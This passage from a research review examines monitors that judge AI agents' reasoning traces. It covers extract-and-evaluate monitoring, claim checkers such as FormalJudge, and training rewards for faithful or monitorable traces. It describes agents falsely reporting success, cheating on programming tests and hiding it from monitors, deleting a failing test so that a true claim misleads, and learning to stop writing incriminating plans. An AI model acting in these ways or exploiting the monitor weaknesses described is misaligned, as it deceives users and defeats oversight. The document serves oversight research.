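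This limits how many false alarms a check can prevent. Suppose a monitor flags 100 claims like this one as deceit (the figures are invented). In 20 cases the claim is true and the tests ran out of the monitor's view, in 70 the agent made an honest mistake, and in 10 it lied. A perfect check clears the 20 true claims, but 70 of the 90 false alarms remain, and the share of flags that are correct rises only from 10% to 12.5%. Clearing the rest requires other evidence about what the agent knew or planned.

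Checking claims should help more when a reasoning trace contains false reassurance. If an agent writes "this is the staging copy, so it is safe to remove" but the connection settings point to the live customer database, the monitor should flag the deletion. It can do so without first judging intent, because the deletion is harmful whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

### Claims that resist checking

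An agent's account of its own reasoning is the hardest kind of claim to check. A benchmark might confirm that one software library is faster than another, but not that the agent chose it for its speed. OpenAI's intervention evaluations rerun a task without a suspected influence, but this can't settle whether the influence mattered in a particular trace. Asking the agent may not help much either. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactive Monitoring* that a monitor's questions to a working agent made later judgements more accurate, but that the agent's answers added no consistent benefit.

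Activation probes are another source of evidence, but they seem least useful for factual claims. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes for fabricated content on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. The probes beat chance on models with more than a billion parameters, but measuring the model's confidence in its output worked better on every model above 410 million. Unlike the confidence measure, a probe can give a warning before the model has written anything.

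Other probes are trained to detect intent directly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a classifier on identical factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The classifier ignores the last five tokens of each statement, so it can't learn to detect whether the statement turned out to be true. The claim-check design needs this separation between truth and intent.

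However, a sincere model isn't necessarily safe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with similar hostility. The probes largely missed the one that rationalised its behaviour, apparently because its text didn't produce the signs of internal conflict that they rely on. A confabulation that the model believes might not produce those signs either. A probe that finds no such signs could therefore help a monitor avoid mistaking an honest error for a lie, but the same result would also make a model that had rationalised harmful behaviour look safe.

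A probe score is also uncertain evidence of what a model believes. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive reports by agents, cites critiques that make this point. Anyone judging intent should treat the score as one piece of evidence among several.

### Selecting evidence without checking it

Aether, a research group, developed extract-and-evaluate monitoring, the best-known two-stage design, after noticing that monitors often quoted incriminating lines from a trace but still gave a low suspicion score. One model reads the task, the trace and the actions, and picks out relevant excerpts. A second model receives only the task and the excerpts, and scores the excerpts from 0 to 100. Neither model checks the claims in the trace.

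Aether first tested the design on existing transcripts in which researchers had given agents a hidden second task. It used GPT-4.1-mini for both roles. The baselines were a monitor that received only the actions, one that received the trace and the actions, and a hybrid that took a weighted average of their scores. Aether set each monitor's threshold to allow a 1% false positive rate on transcripts without a hidden task.

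A bug in the code made the first published results wrong. The table gives the gain in detection over the best baseline, in percentage points. Hidden tasks count as subtle if the monitor that saw only actions caught them less than half the time.

| Hidden tasks | First version | Corrected | Corrected, with GPT-4.1 as the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.7 | 12.0 | 27.3 |
| Subtle | 31.0 | 18.2 | 38.1 |
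| Not subtle | 9.2 | −0.3 | 5.7 |

The correction roughly halved the overall gain and removed the gain on tasks that weren't subtle. In the corrected results, a stronger second model helped far more than Aether had first reported. Using a stronger model takes fairly little extra compute because it reads only the excerpts.

The same researchers later ran a broader study. On single-step coding problems with a GPT-4.1-mini monitor, extract-and-evaluate caught 16.8 percentage points more of the harmful transcripts than the best baseline, again at a false positive rate of 1%. This time the baselines included a monitor that saw only the trace. The gain was 19.9 points on subtle tasks and 31.5 points overall when GPT-4.1 scored the excerpts.

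Extract-and-evaluate helped less in other settings. In long sessions with a personal assistant, the first model fairly often judged the hidden task harmless or found a justification for it, and so left out the most suspicious lines. In that setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored best when given the whole trace and all the actions. The researchers said they were not yet ready to recommend extract-and-evaluate for practical use.

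The design also can't show the second model whether an excerpt is true. If the first model passes on "this is the staging copy" but leaves out the connection settings, the second receives a false reassurance without the evidence against it.

### When less text works better

In seven of the eight combinations of monitor and setting in the broader study, monitors did better with less than the full trace and actions. The researchers call this the less-is-more effect. The monitor given only actions was never the best and was the worst in five of the eight combinations, so the results support filtering the trace rather than removing it.

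The likely reason is that the agents often wrote openly about the hidden task and sometimes quoted it. The monitors then concluded that the user had asked for it, although they also had the user's full instructions. The second model read only a few excerpts, so it could more easily notice that the agent was doing something the user hadn't requested.

A confabulation could mislead a monitor in the same way. If an agent wrongly believes that the user wants old records deleted and mentions this throughout its trace, the repetition may make the deletion look authorised. Selecting excerpts could reduce the effect, but checking the user's messages would address it directly. The agents in this study had real hidden tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about innocent mistakes. The monitors were also weak by current standards, and weaker monitors gained more from filtering. The transcripts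 had at most about 40,000 tokens.

Giving a monitor less text can also give it less evidence. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, had six models review an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out. Each flawed plan had a matching sound plan that differed in a single action. In a retail setting, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 79.5% of flawed plans and 19.4% of sound ones when it reviewed two actions at a time. When it reviewed eight, it rejected almost all plans of both kinds (97.0% of flawed plans and 93.5% of sound ones).

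Much of the monitor's trouble with reviewing eight actions at once came from missing evidence, not from having more to read. It couldn't see the results of the earlier actions because the agent hadn't carried them out yet. When the researchers supplied those results, the gap between the two rejection rates grew from 3.5 percentage points to 49.0. The study tested the review of actions, not of reasoning or intent, but it suggests that a filter should remove unsupported explanations before it removes tool results.

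### Monitors that compare claims with evidence

A model told to verify a report may not do so. Advani asked five models to read customer-service transcripts and identify false reports of success. None exceeded an AUC of 0.65, even with a checklist or the full specification of the task.

On AppWorld, where the models saw only the agents' tool calls, he told them that an agent can't complete a task that requires a change if it only reads data. With this hint, GPT-4o's AUC was only 0.54, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.27, lower than without the hint.

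Simple detectors that count words or tool calls did much better, with AUCs of 0.83 on customer service and 0.95 on AppWorld. On customer service, the detector caught 72% of the false reports by flagging the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, compared with 13% for the best language model. The detector took about a millisecond per transcript, while a call to a language model took about four seconds.

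These detectors rely on patterns that tend to accompany false reports, so they don't check claims either. Half the flags in the 10% test were false alarms. Performance fell to an AUC of about 0.69 when Advani trained a detector on airline tasks and used it on retail tasks, or the reverse. He suggests that large improvements will probably require comparing the agent's record directly with the state of the system.

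Models can be good at checking actions and still poor at checking claims. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model judged 400 simulated customer-support runs, of which 100 were correct and 300 contained one inserted fault. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 33 of the correct runs. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of the correct runs and caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check.

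But in 50 runs, the fault was an invented sentence in the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The model caught only 9 of these, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher. In 11 of the 41 misses, the model mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. These invented sentences are the faults most like the claim about the 14 tests, because nothing in the log supports them.

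Each check took about 10 seconds. Taking a majority vote of three checks raised that to 30 seconds and didn't improve accuracy. Mohammadi also wrote a rule-based checker that took almost no time. It caught every fault of four kinds but none of the invented sentences, because no rule covered the reply's text. The study used one simulated environment with faults that Mohammadi inserted, so the rates may not apply to natural mistakes.

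### Separating the facts from the verdict

FormalJudge (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is the system closest to a full claim check. A language model breaks the user's request into simple questions about what the agent did. Ordinary code reads values such as prices and dates from the log, and the language model answers the questions that need interpretation. A logic solver then combines the answers into a verdict.

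In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300, which meets the budget. But the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the solver rejects the trip. A language model reading the whole record might overlook the one-day difference.

Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with several simpler monitors, all using Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives accuracy averaged over runs by seven agent models.

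| Method | Safe behaviour | Following the user's constraints | Fabricated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| With an organised record | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| With Python code for checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

The gain was largest for fabricated results, the category most relevant to false claims about an agent's own work. However, the correct labels came from a majority vote of three frontier models, so the figures measure agreement with other models rather than with people. Most of FormalJudge's remaining errors occurred when the language model turned the request into questions or extracted facts from the log.

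FormalJudge ignores the agent's explanations. This stops false reassurances from influencing the verdict, but it also prevents the system from using an admission such as "I'll say they passed". FormalJudge could supply the factual part of a claim check, but a separate model would still have to judge intent.

Better access to evidence can help even without a full checker. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary code to group related requests, actions and results, with links to the original record. They asked eight models to read real coding sessions and find the decisions that a user ought to verify. Seven of the eight improved on all three measures, and the eighth improved on one. Claude Sonnet 5's scores rose by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method organises evidence and leaves all judgements of meaning to the monitor. The decisions it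 helps to find may be honest, so the results don't show that it would improve judgements of intent.

Developers can use small specialised models to check claims that a document can settle. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents compact models that compare a claim with a document and reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning first made them 20.6 percentage points more accurate than a version that didn't reason. Checking a whole trace costs more, and *VeryTrace* acknowledges that the cost may prevent some users from using its method.

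### When the check itself is wrong

An incorrect check could do more damage than no check, because the monitor may treat the result as fact when judging intent, as monitors did with the false reference answers in the physics study. For example, if a check wrongly reports that no tests were run, the monitor could suspect a truthful agent of lying.

The risk of a checking error also grows with the number of claims checked. If a checker wrongly contradicts 1% of true claims and its errors are independent, a trace with 37 true claims has about a 31% chance of at least one false contradiction. A developer could reduce this risk by checking only claims that affect the verdict, such as whether a user authorised a deletion.

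Claim checkers also make mistakes like those of the models they check. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed a one-billion-parameter verifier. It sometimes accepted a claim because its wording resembled the source's, rejected one because a detail lacked explicit support, or made up a justification for its verdict. Larger models should do better, but a developer should still pass on the relevant log line or passage so that the monitor can reject a bad check when it judges intent.

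A developer can also check the monitor's accusations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe a training method in which a verifier tests each accusation against the record before the agent receives a penalty. A perfect verifier would score the monitor as follows:

- +c for correctly exposing deception
- 0 for correctly reporting that there is none
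- −c for anything else, including an invented accusation

An imperfect verifier can still reward the right behaviour if its average score for any output is off by at most ε, where ε is less than c/2. Suppose c = 1 and the agent is honest. A correct report of no deception then scores at least −ε, and an invented accusation scores at most −1 + ε. The correct report is sure to score higher only if ε is below 0.5.

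This limit applies to the worst case, not the average. A verifier that is nearly always right but reliably accepts one kind of false accusation could still train the monitor to make that accusation. The full guarantee also requires the penalties to outweigh what the agent gains from deception.

### What extraction can leave out

The extraction step may drop the sentence the monitor needs. Aether examined some of the hidden tasks that its monitor often missed and found that the trace usually mentioned the task, but the excerpts often didn't. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning to select the excerpts raised the gain on subtle tasks from 18.2 to 27.8 percentage points, though a better extractor still won't catch everything.

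Claim extraction can also remove evidence of intent. The prompt that Gekhman and colleagues used to extract facts excludes plans and reasoning steps. That makes sense for checking facts, but a monitor given only those facts would miss a plan such as "I'll skip the check and hide it". The safest solution is to add the check results to the full trace instead of replacing the trace with them. This gives up some of the benefit of shorter input, so a developer might run a second intent judgement on excerpts and review any trace where the two judgements disagree.

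More evidence doesn't guarantee a better judgement. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically generated evidence helped weak monitors notice more harmful behaviour, but that the monitors still explained away some of what they noticed.

### Cost and delay

At 10 seconds per trace, checking a million traces one after another would take about 116 days. A developer can run many checks at once, but would still pay for the computing time. Searching a log for a test command takes almost no computing time, so it makes sense to run such checks on every trace and reserve language models and web searches for unsettled claims that matter to the verdict.

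Delay matters little if the monitor reviews a session after it ends. It matters more if the monitor has to approve each action, because waiting 10 seconds before an agent opens each file could make the agent impractical to use. Even then, a developer can limit slow checks to actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database, where a 10-second wait is a minor inconvenience.

### True statements with a bad purpose

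A claim check can also make a deceptive agent look honest. Suppose an agent deleted the one failing test out of 15 and then ran the rest. Its statement "I ran the tests and all 14 passed" would be true. *AgentDecept* treats concealment and equivocation as forms of deception separate from falsification, and a check for false statements would catch only falsification.

This is a strong reason to score truth and intent separately. In the deleted-test example, the claim would score well for truth, but deleting the test and not mentioning it would raise the intent score. If an agent honestly forgot to run the tests, its claim would score poorly for truth, but its intent score would be low.

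Scoring intent separately from accuracy won't reduce false alarms if the intent model automatically raises its score whenever a check finds a false claim. To test for this, researchers could give the model traces of honest mistakes with and without the check results. The intent score should rise only if a check reveals something about what the agent knew or planned, such as a failed test run that the agent saw before reporting success.

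## Can models be trained to confabulate less without spoiling the trace for monitors?

If a developer trained an agent to stop writing "all 14 tests passed" when it had run no tests, a monitor would have fewer false claims to misjudge. But rewarding a model for what its trace contains can also teach it to write text that only looks sound. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising models for thoughts about misbehaving didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent.

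A developer would want training to remove the false claim about the tests but keep an admission such as "I'll say they passed". Whether training can do that depends on what the reward measures.

### A reward for claims that pass a check

Claims in reasoning traces about chemistry can be checked unusually exactly. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, studied models that work out molecules, for example from a written description. Traces on these tasks often mention functional groups, small arrangements of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. A rule-based program extracted these claims and searched for each group by exact structure matching. It counted a claim as fabricated only if the group was missing from the question, the model's proposed molecule, and the reference answer, if the task had one.

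These fabrications fit the definition of confabulation well, because the models had no evident reason to deceive anyone. The fabrications also often accompanied correct answers. Among the traces in which a model called Chem-R found exactly the right molecule from a description, about 31% contained at least one invented group.

The researchers measured the share of claims that were fabricated at four points along one model line, using the same 16,107 questions each time.

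| Stage | What the training added | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No chemistry training yet | 34.7% |
| Supervised training | Examples of chemical reasoning | 22.1% |
| Chem-R | Reinforcement learning on answers alone | 22.6% |
| Chem-R-Faithful | A reward that also covered the trace's claims | 4.3% |

Rewarding answers alone gave the model no reason to stop inventing groups, because two models that give the same answers earn the same reward whatever their traces contain. The final stage used this reward:

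reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer (only if the trace has no fabricated claim) + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination score ÷ 100) + 0.2 × supported claims

The supported-claims term grows with the number of real groups the trace names, up to five, so the model can't maximize its reward by naming none. If a trace with a correct answer and five real groups also names one invented group, its reward falls by about 0.48, including the 0.40 for the correct answer.

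After this training, 84–91% of traces had no detected fabrication, depending on the type of task, and task performance did not measurably fall. But this was a single training run on one model line, and the same program supplied the reward and graded the result. A chemist checked 257 extracted claims and confirmed 249, but nobody counted the claims the program missed. A model that learned to phrase its fabrications in ways the program didn't recognise would also have seemed to improve.

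Li and colleagues suspect another shortcut: Chem-R-Faithful may settle on a molecule early and then describe it accurately. Its claims would count as supported even if the molecule were wrong, because they are checked against the molecule the model proposes. The model wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of cases, up from 14%.

Training also didn't make the claims more important to the answer. The researchers took correct answers whose traces contained a drafted structure, replaced the functional groups named in the trace with wrong ones, and had the model answer again. This made 5.7% of Chem-R's answers wrong and 1.8% of Chem-R-Faithful's. Replacing the drafted structure instead made 11.4% of Chem-R's answers wrong and 31.9% of Chem-R-Faithful's. Chem-R-Faithful therefore relied more on its drafts but, if anything, less on the claims about functional groups that training had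 made more accurate. A monitor reading those claims would find fewer errors, but wouldn't necessarily learn more about how the model reached its answer.

The researchers didn't test a monitor on any of these traces. The tasks also gave the models no reason to misbehave, so the traces probably contained no admissions of it for the training to remove.

Similar methods exist for other subjects. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalised unsupported steps but preserved credit for valid partial work, which reduced hallucinations without making answers less accurate. *VeriLogic* (2026) uses a formal verifier to check individual steps in logic problems. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) cuts off a small model's trace when it detects an unfaithful step and has the model continue from the sound part. The method relies partly on a trained model to score the steps, and such a scorer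 is probably easier to fool with persuasive wording than a formal verifier is.

### A reward for informative traces

*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a reward that involves no fact check and no monitor. It favours traces that help predict the model's own output. The underlying quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

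Here X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output, and H is uncertainty. The value is high if someone who already knows the prompt can predict the output much better after reading the trace.

To estimate this during training, the researchers have the model write several traces and outputs for one prompt. They then compare how likely each output is after its own trace with its average likelihood after all the traces in the group:

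rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

In this formula, π is the probability the model assigns, |oᵢ| is the length of the output, and n is the number of traces. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. Its average probability is 0.35, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because its own trace would make it no more likely than the other traces do.

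The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the others. It limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

The researchers tried the method on GPT-OSS-120B and three smaller open models. In the coding experiment, they started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor.

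| Version | Cheated | Wrote correct code | Monitor's sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, the model cheated less and the monitor caught far more of the remaining cheating, with few extra false positives. A simple length reward produced traces of about the same length but helped very little. Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating. Removing the limit on changed outputs raised the monitor's false positive rate to about five times that of the full method.

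In another experiment, training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces had made it harder to monitor. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability score and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. A language model assigned that score by judging whether each trace was readable and contained the reasoning needed for the output, not whether the reasoning was true.

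The result most closely related to confabulation comes from three safety benchmarks. A monitor read unfinished traces from a 7-billion-parameter model and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose by 5 to 11 percentage points after training. One apparent reason is that the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then didn't follow it. Such a plan resembles a false statement about the model's next action and can cause a false alarm.

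### Why an informative trace can still be false

Suppose the agent in the running example runs no tests but writes "all 14 tests passed" in its trace and repeats the claim in its final report. A reward for mutual information could still favour the sentence in the trace, because it makes the report easier to predict.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* gives a simple case in which the gap is wider. In half the sessions, the trace describes an honest solution and the model then cheats, and in the other half, the trace describes cheating and the model then solves the task honestly. The trace completely determines the output, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two equally common outcomes. But a monitor that took the text at face value would be wrong every time. The limit on changed outputs makes training less likely to create such a pattern, but it would also tend to preserve one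 that the model already had.

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. The monitor must also be able to extract the information and judge it correctly.

The training made traces agree better with outputs. In the coding experiment, the original model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that only returned memorised test answers. After training, its traces more often described what the program did. This is good evidence that the training reduced unfaithful reasoning, but the researchers didn't check the traces' other factual claims.

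### A reward that includes a monitor

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu and colleagues made a monitor's verdict part of the reward. They added an influence to each prompt, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. A language model judged whether the final answer showed the behaviour the influence was meant to produce. In a separate call, the same model judged whether the trace cited the influence as a reason and committed to that behaviour.

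| | Trace cites the influence and commits | Trace doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't show it | −2 | 0 |

The researchers also tried two methods in which a copy of the model, given extra guidance, taught the original to describe the influence. They tested all three methods on three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, using three monitors other than the one used in the reward. The main monitorability score rose in all 27 combinations, and the stricter score, based on the lower bound, rose in 26. Mistral Small 3.2 gained the most, rising from 45.76 to 76.28 out of 100 after reinforcement learning.

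This reward can favour a false account of the model's reasoning. Suppose the prompt suggests answer D, but the model would have chosen D anyway. A trace that falsely attributes the answer to the suggestion earns +4, while one that truthfully describes an independent calculation earns −2. The evaluation could miss this problem because it measures false alarms only on answers that don't show the behaviour. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores don't establish that the traces are more faithful.

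On tasks that tempt the model to deceive, the reward also gives +4 to an openly deceptive response and 0 to an honest one. A developer who used the reward unchanged might therefore get more deception as well as clearer admissions of it.

### What ordinary training changes

Traces can change even if no developer rewards their content. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how different parts of training affect a model's ability to reason without writing anything down and its ability to control what it writes in its trace. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training, and models with certain changes to their architecture, reasoned better without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence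 for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

Leading models still had little control over their reasoning traces in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. But a little training may be enough to increase it. METR (2026) trained four models on small sets of examples that followed instructions about how to reason, and the share of new instructions the models followed rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

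OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes whether greater control is linked to worse monitoring as an open question. Reinforcement learning can make traces easier to monitor, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this depends strongly on the training data.

None of this work measured false statements, but the two properties probably affect how safely a developer can train against such statements. A model that needs its trace to solve a problem may have to reason more accurately to pass a fact check, while one that can solve the problem without the trace could fill it with true sentences and reach its answer some other way.

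### Is checked truth different enough from a monitor's approval?

An agent that never ran the tests might persuade a monitor that it did by describing them in convincing detail, but the description doesn't change the command log. A reward based on the log therefore gives the agent less reason to write persuasively. This advantage shrinks if the checker is a language model that reads the agent's explanation.

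The agent can still avoid a penalty by leaving the claim out of its trace and making it only in the final report. This would mislead the developer just as much and give the monitor less evidence about intent, since an agent that also writes the falsehood in its reasoning is more likely to believe it. Developers should therefore check the report as well as the trace.

A penalty for false claims could also accidentally remove admissions. For example, a trace might contain "no time for the tests, I'll say they passed", followed by the false claim. If the training method applies one reward to the whole response, as in the chemistry study, a penalty makes every part of that response less likely, including the admission. The agent might learn to run the tests, but it might also learn to stop writing down the plan. Penalising only the false sentence, as step-by-step methods try to do, should reduce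 this risk, though no study appears to have tested whether admissions remain in the trace.

Such a loss could be hard to notice. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes training runs in which OpenAI unintentionally rewarded or penalised the content of traces (CoT means chain of thought, and RL means reinforcement learning). OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid grading traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that a model could learn to stop mentioning a rare harmful goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Anthropic has made similar mistakes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate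 processes*.

Rewarding checked truth is therefore safer than rewarding a monitor's approval, but not safe enough to do without measuring the effect on admissions. A more cautious developer could check and reward only the final report. This would put no direct pressure on the trace, but it might not make the trace more accurate, since rewarding answers alone left Chem-R's fabrication rate at about 22%.
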